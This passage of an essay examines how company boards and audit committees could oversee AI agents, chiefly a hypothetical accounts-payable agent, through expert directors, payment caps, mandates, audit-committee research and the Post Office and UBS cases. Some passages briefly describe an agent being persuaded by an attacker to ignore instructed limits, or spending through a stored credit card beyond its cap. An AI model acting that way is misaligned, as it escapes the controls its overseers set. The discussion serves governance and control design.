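Adding more experts doesn't necessarily solve the problem. LSE Business Review's *Experts on corporate boards* (2016) summarises a study by John Almandoz and András Tilcsik of 1,307 small American banks between 1996 and 2012. Overall, they found no clear relationship between the proportion of bankers on a bank's board and its survival. But among banks that were growing fast, lending in unusual markets or facing intense competition, those with more bankers on the board were more likely to fail.

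Almandoz and Tilcsik looked for explanations in 73 interviews with bank directors, chief executives, regulators and consultants. According to IESE's *Listen to the non-experts* (2016), experienced bankers could be overconfident and slow to adapt, and might hide gaps in their knowledge to live up to their reputation. Directors from other professions often wanted a fuller explanation before agreeing to a loan. Companies adopting AI agents also face a lot of uncertainty, so a board full of enthusiastic technologists might be a risk. But most of the banks had at least two bankers among about ten directors, so the study's warning applies to boards dominated by experts, not to appointing a first expert.

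### Finding the right kind of expert

Gesser and colleagues point out that few people both know AI well and are qualified to be directors of a public company. The best candidates may soon be overstretched. Shapira and Nili describe one cyber expert, a former chief executive, who joined six boards between 2019 and 2023.

Knowledge of AI also goes out of date quickly. An engineer who left the industry for a board seat in 2023 would have known chatbots much better than agents that make payments. A company could look for somebody who still builds agents, but that person may work for a supplier or own shares in one. Gesser and colleagues mention such conflicts of interest but don't think these difficulties should stop a company from appointing a good candidate. The company may have to choose between an expert whose knowledge is current and one who is independent.

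A director can have current knowledge of AI without understanding a particular agent. A retired fraud investigator might think to test the accounts-payable agent with changed bank accounts sooner than a machine-learning researcher would. DeFond and colleagues found that investors responded to accounting expertise but not to financial experience in general, which suggests that it matters how well a director's expertise fits the task. A director who once ran a telecoms company may count as a technology expert and still be no better than the other directors at judging an agent.

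Boards also have a limited number of seats. The D&O Diary's *AI and Corporate Governance* (2026) observes that commentators have at various times called for directors who specialise in cybersecurity, environmental and social issues, staff management and geopolitics. A board that appointed them all would have less room for people who understand the company's own business.

### Hiring advisers instead

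An outside adviser avoids many of these problems. The committee can choose a specialist in payment agents this quarter and a specialist in coding agents the next, and neither specialist needs to know how to serve as a director. Gesser and colleagues recommend advisers for this reason, along with regular briefings from management and basic knowledge of AI for every director.

Shapira and Nili see two advantages in putting the expert on the board instead of hiring an adviser. A director can keep returning to the subject after an adviser's contract would have ended. Overconfident managers may also avoid hiring an adviser who could tell them they are wrong, but they cannot avoid a director. The audit committee could solve this second problem by hiring the adviser itself.

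A committee that hires an outside adviser would still have to decide what to ask for. If it only requests a review of the accounts-payable agent, it may get a test with just 15 forged invoices. An expert director would know to ask for several hundred, run on the version the company will use. An agent that would pay one forged invoice in a hundred has an 86% chance of catching all 15 forgeries in the smaller test, but only a 5% chance of catching all of them in a test with 300. The expert doesn't have to run the test or understand the agent's software. The expert would also notice if the adviser's report left out the number of forgeries.

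A technology committee can bring several experts together, which makes it less likely that everyone will defer to the same person. It could decide what tests an agent must pass and report the results to the audit committee, which would still vote on the proposal. This would also save the experts time, because they could set one standard test for every agent that makes payments instead of examining each agent themselves.

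## The case for approving limits on an agent instead of the agent

People who want boards to approve limits ask how much damage an agent could do if it behaved as badly as possible. If an accounts-payable agent can pay only the bank accounts on file, and no more than $200,000 a day, the audit committee can work out much of the answer without knowing anything about the AI model. An expert director who orders a test with 300 forged invoices learns only how the agent handled those 300.

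The World Economic Forum tells boards to give up "the illusion of total control" and design an "architecture of constraint". It thinks the main risk lies in how boards define what they delegate rather than in how the systems behave. KPMG likewise expects boards to move from monitoring AI adoption to governing AI's authority. In practice, directors would vote on the agent's written limits, or mandate.

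A mandate makes the directors' ignorance less dangerous because its limits can keep the possible loss small. In Aghion and Tirole's model, an uninformed board could safely follow management's recommendation only if that loss was small. Suppose the agent saves $500,000 a year. If its worst failure would cost $400,000, the agent would still save money even if it failed that badly once a year. If the worst failure would cost $5 million, it would have to happen less than once every ten years for the agent to save money, and a trial of a few months could not establish that.

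### What a mandate contains

The table shows a mandate that the committee might approve for the accounts-payable agent.

| Part of the mandate | Accounts-payable agent |
|---|---|
| Permitted actions and data | Read invoices, orders and delivery records; pay bank accounts on file; no editing of supplier records |
| Caps | $25,000 per payment and $200,000 per day |
| Actions that need a person | Larger payments, and any payment to a new or changed bank account |
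| Named executive | The chief financial officer, who can halt payments without asking permission |
| Conditions for stopping | Two payments to wrong accounts in a week, or a failure of the payment log |
| Changes that need fresh approval | Higher caps, access to another system, or a different model |

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), is the most detailed official guidance on such limits. It distinguishes an agent's action-space, which is what its tools and permissions allow it to do, from its autonomy, which is its freedom to decide how to pursue a goal. Permissions can make some failures impossible. If the payment tool accepts only accounts on file, and the agent cannot edit that file, a forged email cannot trick the agent into paying a different account. IMDA also suggests that people should not be able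 to give an agent more access than they have themselves, so a clerk who may not change bank details could not authorise the agent to change them.

Listing an agent's tools is less informative when the tool is a whole computer. IMDA warns that a computer-use agent, which scrolls, clicks and types, can do anything a person could do with its computer and browser. A mandate for such an agent has to restrict which accounts it can log in to and which websites it can visit.

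One of IMDA's case studies describes an agent similar to the accounts-payable agent. Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong, uses it to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that lists the employee records the agent may use, the limits on expense claims and a cap on total transfers, set at total base salaries plus a margin. Separate hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks anything outside it. Payroll suits this method unusually well because the company knows almost exactly what it should pay. Supplier invoices vary more from month to month, so their cap needs a wider margin. Terminal 3 sells this kind of technology, and the case study does not report how well the design has worked.

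IMDA recommends human approval before irreversible actions and gives payments as an example. But having a person approve all 4,000 invoices would defeat the purpose of the agent, so the committee must choose which payments matter most. Approvers may also stop paying attention. IMDA suggests measuring how often they overrule the agent and how quickly they respond, since very few refusals or very fast answers may indicate rubber-stamping. IMDA advises that the system refuse an action when nobody is available to approve it.

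Naming an accountable executive is pointless if that person has no control over the agent. In a survey by IBM (2026), two-thirds of chief information and technology officers said they were accountable for AI systems they did not fully control. The chief financial officer in the accounts-payable case can halt payments but probably cannot prevent the supplier from updating the model.

Stopping the agent is also harder if nobody else can make the payments. IMDA warns that staff may forget how to do critical work by hand once agents have taken it over. If the company no longer employs enough people to check invoices manually, the chief financial officer may hesitate to stop a faulty agent because hundreds of suppliers would go unpaid. The mandate should therefore specify who will pay the invoices while the agent is off.

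IMDA proposes that companies decide in advance what triggers a review of an agent. Triggers might include a model update, a modified tool, worse performance or a new legal requirement. Small edits to an agent's instructions could get a light review, while a new model or greater autonomy might need a full one. A committee that meets quarterly cannot vote on every update, but it could let internal audit rerun a standard test after a change of model, and vote itself only when management wants to loosen a limit. This procedure will miss some updates because some suppliers change their models without telling customers. A cap in the company's own payment system still applies after those updates.

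### Delegated authority and bank risk limits

Boards already approve limits on people. Many companies have a schedule of delegated authority, which lists who may commit the company to what, and up to what amount. A department head might be able to sign contracts worth up to $50,000 and the chief financial officer up to $1 million, with anything larger going to the board. Directors approve the schedule without evaluating every department head, by deciding how much the company is willing to risk on one person's judgement.

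The accounts-payable agent could have its own line in the schedule, but the schedule alone would control the agent less well than it controls a manager. A manager who exceeds a limit may lose their job, and can sign only so many contracts before a colleague notices. An agent has no job to lose and can make a hundred payments in the time a manager takes to read one contract. It therefore needs a cap on its total payments and software that blocks any payment that would exceed it.

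Bank risk limits are a closer comparison. A bank's board typically approves how much risk the whole bank may take, even though few directors could price the derivatives its desks trade. Managers then divide that total into limits for individual trading desks, such as the largest position a desk may hold or the loss at which it must stop trading.

Banks have also learned that some limits are easier to loosen than others. One common limit is on value at risk, a statistical estimate of the loss a portfolio should exceed only on rare days. In January 2012, JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office exceeded its value-at-risk limit. The bank temporarily raised the limit, then adopted a new model that roughly halved the measured risk. The office's credit trades later lost more than $6 billion.

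Anyone can check a cap of $200,000 a day by adding up the payments. But suppose the mandate instead let the agent pay any invoice that it was at least 95% confident was genuine. After an update, the agent might report higher confidence and pay more invoices, even though nobody had changed the 95% limit. Directors who cannot evaluate the model should prefer limits that someone can check without it.

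### How much the caps could save

The company's 4,000 invoices a month come to about 190 per working day. With a cap of $25,000 per payment and no other limit, the agent could in theory pay out about $4.75 million a day. A daily cap of $200,000 reduces this by 96%. If the company also discovers errors and stops the agent within two days, it can lose at most about $400,000. More generally,

maximum loss = daily cap × working days until someone stops the agent.

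| Time until someone stops the agent | $25,000 cap per payment only | With a $200,000 daily cap |
|---|---|---|
| 2 working days | $9.5 million | $400,000 |
| 21 working days (a month) | about $100 million | $4.2 million |
| 63 working days (a quarter) | about $300 million | $12.6 million |

Actual losses would almost certainly be much smaller, because these figures assume that every payment is wrong and as large as the caps allow. The maximum loss depends on how quickly somebody notices the problem as well as on the daily cap. A board that is told the maximum loss is $400,000 is therefore relying on somebody noticing within two days.

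That promise is unrealistic for some errors, such as paying a copied invoice with a changed bank account. The real supplier may not complain until the payment is a month overdue, and by then the maximum loss has risen to $4.2 million. The mandate deals with this fraud better by holding every payment to a changed account until an employee has phoned the supplier. That way, the money stays in the company however long the fraud goes unnoticed.

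A cap must also be high enough for ordinary business. Suppose the company receives 170 invoices below $2,500 on a typical day, averaging $600, and 20 larger ones, averaging $9,000. They total $282,000, so a $200,000 cap would leave genuine suppliers unpaid every day, and the finance department would soon ask for a higher cap.

The committee could lower the cap per payment instead. If the agent may pay only invoices below $2,500, it handles 170 invoices worth $102,000. Staff handle the other 20, which takes five hours at fifteen minutes each. The committee could then reduce the daily cap to $150,000, which would limit a two-day loss to $300,000. The agent would still process almost 90% of the invoices. The committee can calculate all this from last year's payment records without knowing anything about AI.

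### Where limits fail

A payment cap limits only the harm an agent can do by making payments. The agent could still send suppliers' bank details to a stranger, or wrongly reject invoices, which might bankrupt a small supplier. Restricting the agent's access to data can prevent some of this harm. At Terminal 3, the payroll agent works with reference codes and never receives salaries or bank account numbers, so it has no such data to leak. To protect suppliers from wrongful rejections, the mandate would need to set minimum requirements as well as caps, such as a rule that a person reviews any invoice the agent has rejected twice.

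Small permitted actions can add up to a large loss. A fraudster who sends five false invoices of $900 every working day takes $4,500 a day, about 2% of the $200,000 daily cap. Over a year of 252 working days, that is more than $1.1 million. A monthly cap on payments to each new supplier would limit this fraud much more than the daily cap does.

Agents can also cause losses together while each stays within its own mandate. Suppose the company adds a purchasing agent to place orders and a warehouse agent to record deliveries. The purchasing agent orders from a fake supplier, the warehouse agent accepts a forged delivery note, and the accounts-payable agent pays because the documents match. Matching used to be a good check because different people produced the order and the delivery record. IMDA warns that a mistake at one step can grow at later ones, and that testing agents individually may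 not reveal how they behave as a group. KPMG adds that a standard protocol for communication between agents makes their actions easier to trace but is not itself a control.

The committee also needs a cap for all the agents combined. Thirty agents that can each spend $200,000 a day can together spend $6 million a day, even if the committee would never have approved that total.

Limits also tend to loosen. HSToday's *CISA and Partners Release Guide to Secure Adoption of Agentic AI* lists "privilege creep" among the risks that cybersecurity agencies identified in a joint 2026 guide. The finance department might raise the daily cap to $600,000 for the year-end rush and forget to lower it in January. The maximum two-day loss would then be $1.2 million, three times what the committee had approved. To prevent this, the company could make temporary increases expire automatically and have the payment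 system report every cap change directly to internal audit.

Directors may also be unable to tell whether a limit is enforced. "The agent cannot pay more than $25,000" could mean the payment system rejects larger amounts, or only that the rule is in the agent's instructions. The agent may misread an instruction, or an attacker may persuade the agent to ignore it. IMDA therefore prefers controls that block an action outright to prompts telling an agent not to take it. A director can find out which kind of limit the company has by asking what would reject a payment of $25,001, who can change that setting, and when somebody last tried to exceed the limit.

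### What governments and companies advised in 2026

Singapore launched its framework in January 2026 and revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains that compliance is voluntary but that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. IMDA asks "key decision makers" to define what agents may be used for and what data they may access. But these include board members, senior executives and department heads, so a company could follow the advice while its finance department set all the limits on its own agent.

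IMDA's case studies suggest how a board could set limits for many agents at once. Dayos, a business software company, sorted requests to its IT department by how much damage a mistake would do, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, it diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the solution. It does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. A board with thirty agents could approve categories like these and leave management to place each agent in one. Internal audit could then check for agents in too lenient a category.

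Western cybersecurity agencies were more cautious than IMDA. In May, the American agency CISA (2026) announced joint guidance with the US National Security Agency and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. According to Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance*, the agencies want organisations to use agents mainly for low-risk tasks that do not involve sensitive data, and to introduce them gradually. By that standard, the accounts-payable agent would be a doubtful first project, because it moves money and handles suppliers' bank details. IMDA describes agents that need approval only for payments above a set amount. The committee could satisfy both IMDA and the cybersecurity agencies by having the agent only propose payments for the first three months, then letting it make small ones.

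Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argued in October 2026 that companies should treat advanced AI models as potential insider risks, like employees with access to important systems. *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* (Constantin, 2026) reports his view that any capable insider can make mistakes or come under an attacker's control, though he does not think the models are malicious. Companies already check powerful employees' identities, restrict their privileges and record what they do. Nadella wants the controls on AI to sit outside the model, so that companies "separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it".

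Nadella's seven principles include that no model should check its own work, that audits should not depend on the model under review, and that an authorised person should always be able to stop a model in the middle of a task. In accounts payable, these principles would rule out a daily cap that exists only in the agent's instructions, and a second copy of the same model as the only reviewer of the agent's payments. The supplier's safety record would also be a poor reason to raise the caps, since Nadella thinks a provider's assurances do not relieve a company of its own responsibility. Microsoft sells both AI models and software for controlling them, so it would profit if companies took this advice, but IMDA, which sells neither, had already recommended controls outside the model.

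Companies seem to rely on limits more often than they estimate the losses those limits would prevent. IBM's *Eight in Ten EMEA Enterprises Escalate AI Incidents to Board or C-Suite* (2026) reports a survey that Censuswide conducted for IBM between 14 and 24 September 2026. It covered 3,221 executives at organisations with at least 1,000 employees in six European countries, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. When a company wanted to deploy AI faster than its governance was ready for, 56% said it went ahead within agreed risk limits and 33% said it waited. Only 37% had a formal, board-reviewed estimate of the financial risk from gaps in their AI governance.

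In the same survey, 80% of executives said that an AI-related incident had reached their board or senior executives in the past year. Of those, 40% reported changing their AI governance policy or framework in response. Nordqvist (2026), in *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds*, points out that these are executives' own reports and not an independent audit. IBM also sells AI governance products and has an interest in making the problem look large. The 80% includes data exposure, security breaches and wrong decisions as well as agent failures, and some of the incidents may have reached only executives, so the figure does not show how many boards had dealt with a faulty agent. Leaving the policy unchanged is not necessarily negligent, because the right response to a minor incident may be to repair the agent.

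The survey also suggests that responsibility is often unclear. Although 98% of the executives said their organisation had formally assigned responsibility for AI risk at board level, they disagreed about who answers for an agent's mistakes. Only 17% gave the most common answer, the chief information or technology officer.

### Whether limits only move the technical judgement

Critics can object that judging a mandate requires the same expertise as judging the agent. Somebody has to know which systems the agent can reach, how long an error would go unnoticed and whether the payment system enforces the cap. If directors cannot judge a technical answer about the agent, they may not be able to judge one about its limits either.

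Supporters reply that limits are easier to test. Finding out how the agent treats forged invoices takes hundreds of attempts, and the result may not hold after the next update. The company also might not be able to trust the test. To test the caps, an internal auditor submits an invoice for $25,001 and then a batch of smaller ones that total $200,001. A few attempts are enough because the payment system is ordinary software that behaves consistently, and a director could watch the test and understand it. The result still holds if the supplier changes the model, as long as nobody changes the payment system.

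This reply works best for limits on money that leaves through a single system. Limits on information are harder to test, as another of IMDA's case studies shows. City Developments, a Singapore property company, wanted to know whether its AI system would give employees data they had no right to see. Testers from the consultancy Knovel Engineering used seven accounts with different access rights across four areas of the business. They asked indirect questions over several turns, such as a property employee asking about a hotel's revenue, and compared the answers with those that authorised users received. Even a perfect result would have shown only that the system withheld restricted data when asked those questions.

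A test of the payment cap has a milder version of the same weakness. It shows that the payment system blocks a $25,001 payment, but the agent might still be able to spend money another way, such as with a company credit card stored in a browser. Someone with technical skill still has to look for these other ways. That task is much narrower than predicting what the agent will do with every possible invoice, and the committee can hire an outside tester to do it on a fixed budget.

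The directors decide how much the company can afford to lose, which is the kind of judgement they are appointed to make. They can still get it wrong if management proposes limits too high to restrict anything. A daily cap of $4 million could be too high and still pass every test an auditor could devise. The committee should ask how much the company paid out on its busiest day last year. If it was $400,000, management would have to explain why the agent needs ten times as much.

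## Do committees that depend on management ever change the outcome?

A committee that asks why the accounts-payable agent needs a daily cap of $4 million may get the cap lowered, or it may hear a confident answer and approve the cap anyway. If lay directors can approve well, managers should have to revise or withdraw some proposals, but most should pass largely unchanged if approval is a ritual or if management decides regardless of what the board signs. Audit committees are a good source of evidence because they have always relied on managers and auditors for most of what they know about the accounts.

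### What people inside audit committees say

For *The role of the audit committee within the UK framework*, Spira (1998) interviewed 21 people between 1994 and 1996, mostly committee chairs, other outside directors, finance directors and auditors at large British companies. Spira was not allowed to watch any meetings, so the study relies on participants' accounts. In *Ceremonies of Governance*, Spira (1999) argued from these interviews that audit committee meetings are partly a performance. Members ask questions to show their independence, managers and auditors answer, and everyone leaves with a comfort that eventually reaches investors and lenders.

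One finance director, who had earlier audited the same company, said the audit firm's senior partner had to attend meetings despite having "no role at all", while the manager who knew what was going on stayed away. The same could happen with the accounts-payable agent if the chief financial officer presents it and the clerk who sorts out its mistakes never attends.

Spira's interviewees doubted that a committee could stop a determined fraudster, and several mentioned Robert Maxwell, the publisher who plundered his companies' pension funds. Some still thought a committee might deter wrongdoing. Spira concluded that the benefits of audit committees for corporate governance were unproven.

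Other researchers found more substance in committee meetings. *Audit Committees* (Brennan and Kirwan, 2015) reviews 20 studies, most based on interviews or questionnaires. In one, Gendron and colleagues (2004) sympathised with Spira's view but concluded that the meetings they studied were "not mere rituals". One committee member they interviewed kept "probing and pushing" the external auditors to make them answer to the committee rather than to management.

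Beasley, Carcello and colleagues (2009), in *The Audit Committee Oversight Process*, interviewed 42 audit committee members at American public companies after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Many said they tried to monitor financial reporting effectively and to avoid joining ceremonial committees. Yet the researchers found both substantive monitoring and ceremony in all six areas of committee work they examined. A committee may therefore closely challenge an accounting estimate it understands but approve an AI agent with little questioning.

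People who agree to such interviews may also take the work more seriously than those who refuse. Spira found many of her interviewees through personal contacts, at a time when large companies were keen to show that they welcomed a new governance code. Even honest participants can disagree about what happened. An internal auditor in her study complained that the committee hardly discussed the issues he raised, but the minutes indicated that internal audit had dominated the discussions.

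### Influence before the meeting

*On the constitution of audit committee effectiveness* (Gendron and Bédard, 2006) examines how people who attend audit committee meetings come to see the committee as effective. It finds that this belief comes partly from members' backgrounds and the ceremony of the meetings, as well as from the substance of the discussion. Distinguished colleagues and well-organised papers could give directors the same confidence in the accounts-payable agent without showing them how it handles a forged invoice.

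Members in that study also believed they counterbalanced management's power, because managers had to respond to internal audit's recommendations. Brennan and Kirwan report that members seldom had to settle a dispute between managers and auditors. Members thought the committee's power forced the two sides to agree privately beforehand.

If they were right, an uneventful meeting could be a sign of the committee's influence. A finance director who expects the committee to back the auditor may correct the accounts before the meeting to avoid an argument. But the director and the auditor might also settle beforehand to keep the committee out of the dispute, and the meeting would look the same.

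Turley and Zaman's case study, *Audit committee effectiveness* (2007), supports the members' view. They interviewed the committee chair, auditors and senior managers, and found that the committee had its most significant effects outside formal meetings. People in the company used the committee as a threat, an ally or an arbiter in their disputes. An internal auditor who wants to test the accounts-payable agent with forged invoices might get permission just by offering to raise the matter with the committee chair.

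Other studies give reasons for doubt. Beattie and colleagues, also reviewed by Brennan and Kirwan, asked about discussions between finance directors and audit partners, and found that audit committees had no part in 25% of those about auditing and 35% of those about financial reporting. External audit partners told Cohen and colleagues in 2002 that committee members often lacked expertise and that their questions were too basic to resolve contentious issues with management. Salleh and Stewart found that committees in Malaysia did help to resolve very material disputes, by controlling the agenda, gathering information and suggesting solutions, but generally avoided taking sides.

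These committees could change the outcome by supporting one informed party against another. An external auditor examines the accounts, knows as much about the disputed entry as the finance director, and can refuse to give a clean opinion. A committee approving an AI agent may lack this advantage. If nobody outside the finance department has tested the accounts-payable agent, the committee has no informed opponent to support.

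### How ready committees are for AI

Tremblay and Gendron found in 2011 that committee members often followed the tougher rules introduced after Enron superficially and kept to their established ways of working. The exception was that committees negotiated less hard for lower audit fees, because they had come to see a connection between fees and quality. That change could affect the accounts by giving the auditor more time to look for mistakes, and directors can make it without technical knowledge.

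Later interviews still found committees that felt poorly equipped. Ouertani (2019) interviewed 33 people who attended audit committee meetings at Tunisian listed companies and found that the committees lacked the means to do what the law required. In Canada, Malsch and Couchoux interviewed audit committee members at listed companies. According to Smith School of Business' *The Illusion of Control at the Heart of Auditing*, a significant portion did not think they had the necessary financial and accounting knowledge. Directors who feel unqualified to judge accounts, their committee's main business for decades, will probably feel even less qualified to judge an AI agent.

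Committees also tend to focus more on broad oversight than on specific controls. *How U.S. audit committees oversee internal control over financial reporting* (2021) surveyed committee members and found that they spent the most time on monitoring and the company's general control environment, and the least on information and communication and on specific controls over revenue. A committee with similar habits might discuss the company's AI policy at length but never ask what happens when a supplier's bank account changes.

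In September 2026, the Center for Audit Quality, which represents American audit firms, and Deloitte published a survey of nearly 250 audit committee chairs and members. According to Deloitte's *Audit Committee Practices Report, 5th edition*, AI governance was among respondents' top three priorities, but 82% described their oversight of it as emerging or limited. Seventy percent said technology skills, including AI, would most improve their committee. Cohn (2026) likewise reported in *Audit committees focusing on emerging risks like AI* that members' readiness was still developing.

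Both sponsors could gain from this result, because audit firms sell advice and assurance on AI. But directors have little reason to make their own oversight sound worse than it is, so the 82% figure is more credible than it would be if it measured confidence. External auditors see the same difficulty. In Corporate Board Member's *What Audit Partners Are Seeing On AI* (2026), 57% of audit partners named AI governance as one of the biggest challenges for audit committees, compared with 51% for cybersecurity.

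The survey measures how directors rate their oversight, not whether that oversight changes decisions. A committee that rates its oversight "limited" may refuse an agent because it knows its limits, and another may rate its oversight mature because it has a policy, a register and a quarterly report. Among respondents, 41% chose higher-quality discussion and challenge as one of their three main opportunities to improve.

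### What the Post Office's board knew about Horizon

The UK Post Office, whose only shareholder is the government, began installing Horizon, a computer system that kept its branches' accounts, in 1999. When Horizon showed that money was missing, the Post Office usually held the sub-postmaster who ran the branch responsible. Incorrect data from Horizon led to the wrongful conviction of 700 sub-postmasters between 1999 and 2015, according to the BBC's *Ex-Post Office chair denies hiding key Horizon report*.

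By mid-November 2026, the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry had published only the first volume of its final report, which deals with the human impact and compensation. Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* (2026) explains that people the inquiry intends to criticise have a right to respond first. The inquiry had therefore published no findings on the board's conduct, though its hearings had produced extensive testimony and many documents.

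The first volume contains one relevant finding. The inquiry's chair, Sir Wyn Williams, was satisfied that a number of senior and less senior employees knew, or should have known, that the original version of Horizon could make errors (quoted in Jones, 2025, *Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry Report vol 1*). Evidence from the hearings shows how far four warnings were passed on.

| Date | Warning | How far it went |
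|---|---|---|
| 2011 | The external auditor raised doubts about Horizon | The new chair of the board |
| July 2013 | Investigators reported two faults that had affected 76 branches | The whole board |
| July 2013 | A barrister found that an expert witness had not disclosed known faults | Managers and lawyers |
| February 2016 | A review for the next chair called for further work on Horizon and past prosecutions | The chair, a few managers and lawyers |

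Alice Perkins, who chaired the Post Office board in 2011, met a partner from the auditor, Ernst & Young, soon after taking the job. In her note of the meeting, she described Horizon as a risk and asked whether it captured data accurately. That was the right question, and she did not need to be an engineer to ask it. The Post Office did not appoint independent investigators, Second Sight, until 2012, after pressure from members of Parliament.

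Second Sight's interim report reached the board in July 2013. The investigators described the two faults but said they had so far found no evidence of system-wide problems. A director who wanted reassurance could take it from that finding. The board's minutes recorded a concern that the review exposed the company to claims of wrongful prosecution. The directors could not have found a fault in the software themselves, but they had enough information to ask which convictions relied on Horizon data, and they could have had someone outside the company check those convictions.

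Simon Clarke, a barrister who advised the Post Office on prosecutions, wrote on 15 July 2013 that an engineer from Fujitsu, Horizon's supplier, had given evidence for the Post Office without disclosing faults he knew about. The board met the next day. Susan Crichton, the Post Office's senior lawyer, waited outside the room while the chief executive presented the paper on Second Sight's review. Directors later told the inquiry that they had not seen Clarke's warning at the time.

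The last warning reached the chair of the board. Tim Parker, who became chair in October 2015, asked a senior barrister, Jonathan Swift, what more the Post Office should do about sub-postmasters' complaints. A government minister had asked Parker to look into the matter, according to Swift's statement to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2024). In his February 2016 review, Swift wrote that the accusation that the Post Office had bullied sub-postmasters into pleading guilty was "a stain on the character of the business". He recommended further work, including on whether Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts remotely.

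The BBC reports that only four copies of Swift's review existed and that none went to the board or the government. Parker said he had followed the advice of the company's lawyers. At the inquiry he called the review "relatively reassuring", according to Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Chairman Tim Parker*. In 2019, after hundreds of sub-postmasters had sued, the High Court ruled that faults in Horizon had caused shortfalls in branch accounts.

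The case supports the view that controlling information gives someone control of the decision, but the person who kept Swift's review from the directors was their own chair, who had no part in building Horizon or prosecuting anyone. Making directors independent of management would not have prevented this, but a rule that every director receives any outside review in full might have. Boards that approve AI agents could adopt the same rule for test reports, including those that lawyers would prefer to keep confidential.

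Nobody can know what the board would have done with the two warnings it never saw, but its response to Second Sight's report suggests that it might have treated them mainly as a legal problem. To correct the convictions, the directors would have needed Clarke's and Swift's findings and a willingness to act on them.

### What UBS's leaders knew about its mortgage losses

In 2007, the Swiss bank UBS lost about $18.7 billion on investments linked to American home loans. It explained the losses in the *Shareholder Report on UBS's Write-Downs*, published in April 2008. About half came from "super senior" securities backed by pools of mortgage debt. Other investors in each pool would bear the first losses, so rating agencies gave the super senior securities their highest rating, and the bank's risk managers relied on that rating.

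UBS insured many of these holdings against only a small loss, generally 2% to 4% of their value, which seemed enough based on past price movements. The bank's risk system treated the holdings as fully protected, so they added almost nothing to the reported value at risk.

Suppose a bank holds $1 billion of such securities and insures against the first $30 million of losses, or 3% of their value. If the securities lose 30% of their value, the bank loses $270 million after insurance on a position that its risk report had shown as nearly riskless. The finance department's claim that the accounts-payable agent handled 99.2% of invoices without an exception has a similar flaw, because both figures are defined in a way that leaves out the failure that matters.

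The bank's top managers and directors did not learn the size of the super senior holdings until about August 2007, when the market was already collapsing. Earlier reports had subtracted the insured positions from the total, so a director who read every page would still not have found the holdings.

However, the bank's leaders had other reasons to ask questions. In May 2007, UBS closed Dillon Read Capital Management, its in-house hedge fund, after the fund lost money on American mortgages. Anyone who knew about that closure could have asked for a list of every mortgage investment in the bank at full value, before subtracting any insurance. The shareholder report criticises risk managers for not warning senior bodies about the limits of their figures, but acknowledges that those bodies did not challenge the findings persistently enough.

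UBS had an interest in presenting its leaders as misinformed rather than reckless. But its regulator, the Swiss Federal Banking Commission, also investigated and concluded that the leaders had not understood the scale of the exposure until August. The explanation therefore seems broadly right, though it leaves open why nobody had insisted on a simpler measure, such as the total in dollars.

### The successes that leave no record

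The Post Office and UBS cases are famous because they failed, and failures like these and Boeing's lead to inquiries and lawsuits that make board papers public. When a committee persuades management to drop a dangerous project, the company has no reason to announce it, and there is no loss for a journalist to investigate. If 100 committees each quietly stopped a dangerous project and five others each approved one that failed, the public record would contain only the five failures.

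One way around this problem is to study a group of companies whether or not they failed, as *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2013) did with large American banks. The paper scored each bank on the strength of its risk management, including the seniority and pay of its chief risk officer and the experience and activity of the board's risk committee. Banks with higher scores before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans and performed better during it.

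The result suggests that banks could avoid some of the damage, but the score covers both the board committee and the chief risk officer, so much of the benefit may have come from the officer. Cautious banks may also have been more likely both to appoint powerful risk officers and to avoid risky loans. The study is stronger evidence for giving directors an informed ally inside the company than for relying on their vote.

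If companies kept the first drafts and withdrawn proposals for their AI agents, the committee's defenders and critics could count the times it quietly got a proposal changed or withdrawn, as well as its failures.

### When people check automated decisions

A committee that cannot evaluate an AI agent may be reassured by a promise that an employee will check the agent's work. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies on this kind of oversight that governments had proposed or adopted. Some restrict decisions made without any human involvement, some require that a person be able to overrule the algorithm, and others require that the person's involvement be "meaningful".

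Green argued that people are mostly unable to do what human-oversight policies expect of them, because they rely too much on automated advice, overrule it in the wrong cases, or both. Green also argued that the policies make flawed systems easier to adopt, since an agency can point to the human reviewer as a safeguard and blame that person when something goes wrong. Green proposed requiring agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that the planned human checks work. Under this proposal, the public could then review the plan and reject it.

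The same test would suit the accounts-payable agent. Before the committee counts a clerk's review as a safeguard, the company could put forged invoices in the clerk's queue and report how many the clerk catches. That would give the committee evidence of how well the review works, which it can't get from a policy that only shows someone intended a review.

A simple calculation shows why checking gets harder as systems improve. Suppose an agent makes the right decision with probability *a*. A reviewer corrects a share *c* of its mistakes but wrongly overrules a share *w* of its correct decisions. Review reduces the total number of mistakes only if

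(1 − *a*)*c* > *aw*.

If the agent is right 99% of the time and the reviewer catches 60% of its mistakes, review reduces the total number of errors only when the reviewer wrongly overrules less than about 0.6% of the agent's correct decisions. But if paying a forged invoice is 50 times as bad as delaying a real one, review is worthwhile even when the reviewer wrongly stops up to about 30% of correct payments.

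Experiments suggest that reviewers also pay less attention to a system they trust. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua gave 181 professional recruiters AI advice of varying quality on job applications. Recruiters with the better AI put in less effort and judged the applications less accurately than those with the worse one. Reviewers of a more reliable accounts-payable agent might likewise be less careful and miss more of its rare mistakes.

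It also matters when reviewers see the AI's output. In *The Impact of AI Errors in a Human-in-the-Loop Process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge whether defendants were guilty. Incorrect AI advice did more harm when participants saw it before making their own judgement than when they saw it afterward. A company could have clerks examine a sample of invoices before they see what the agent decided, though this takes longer than just marking the invoices as reviewed.

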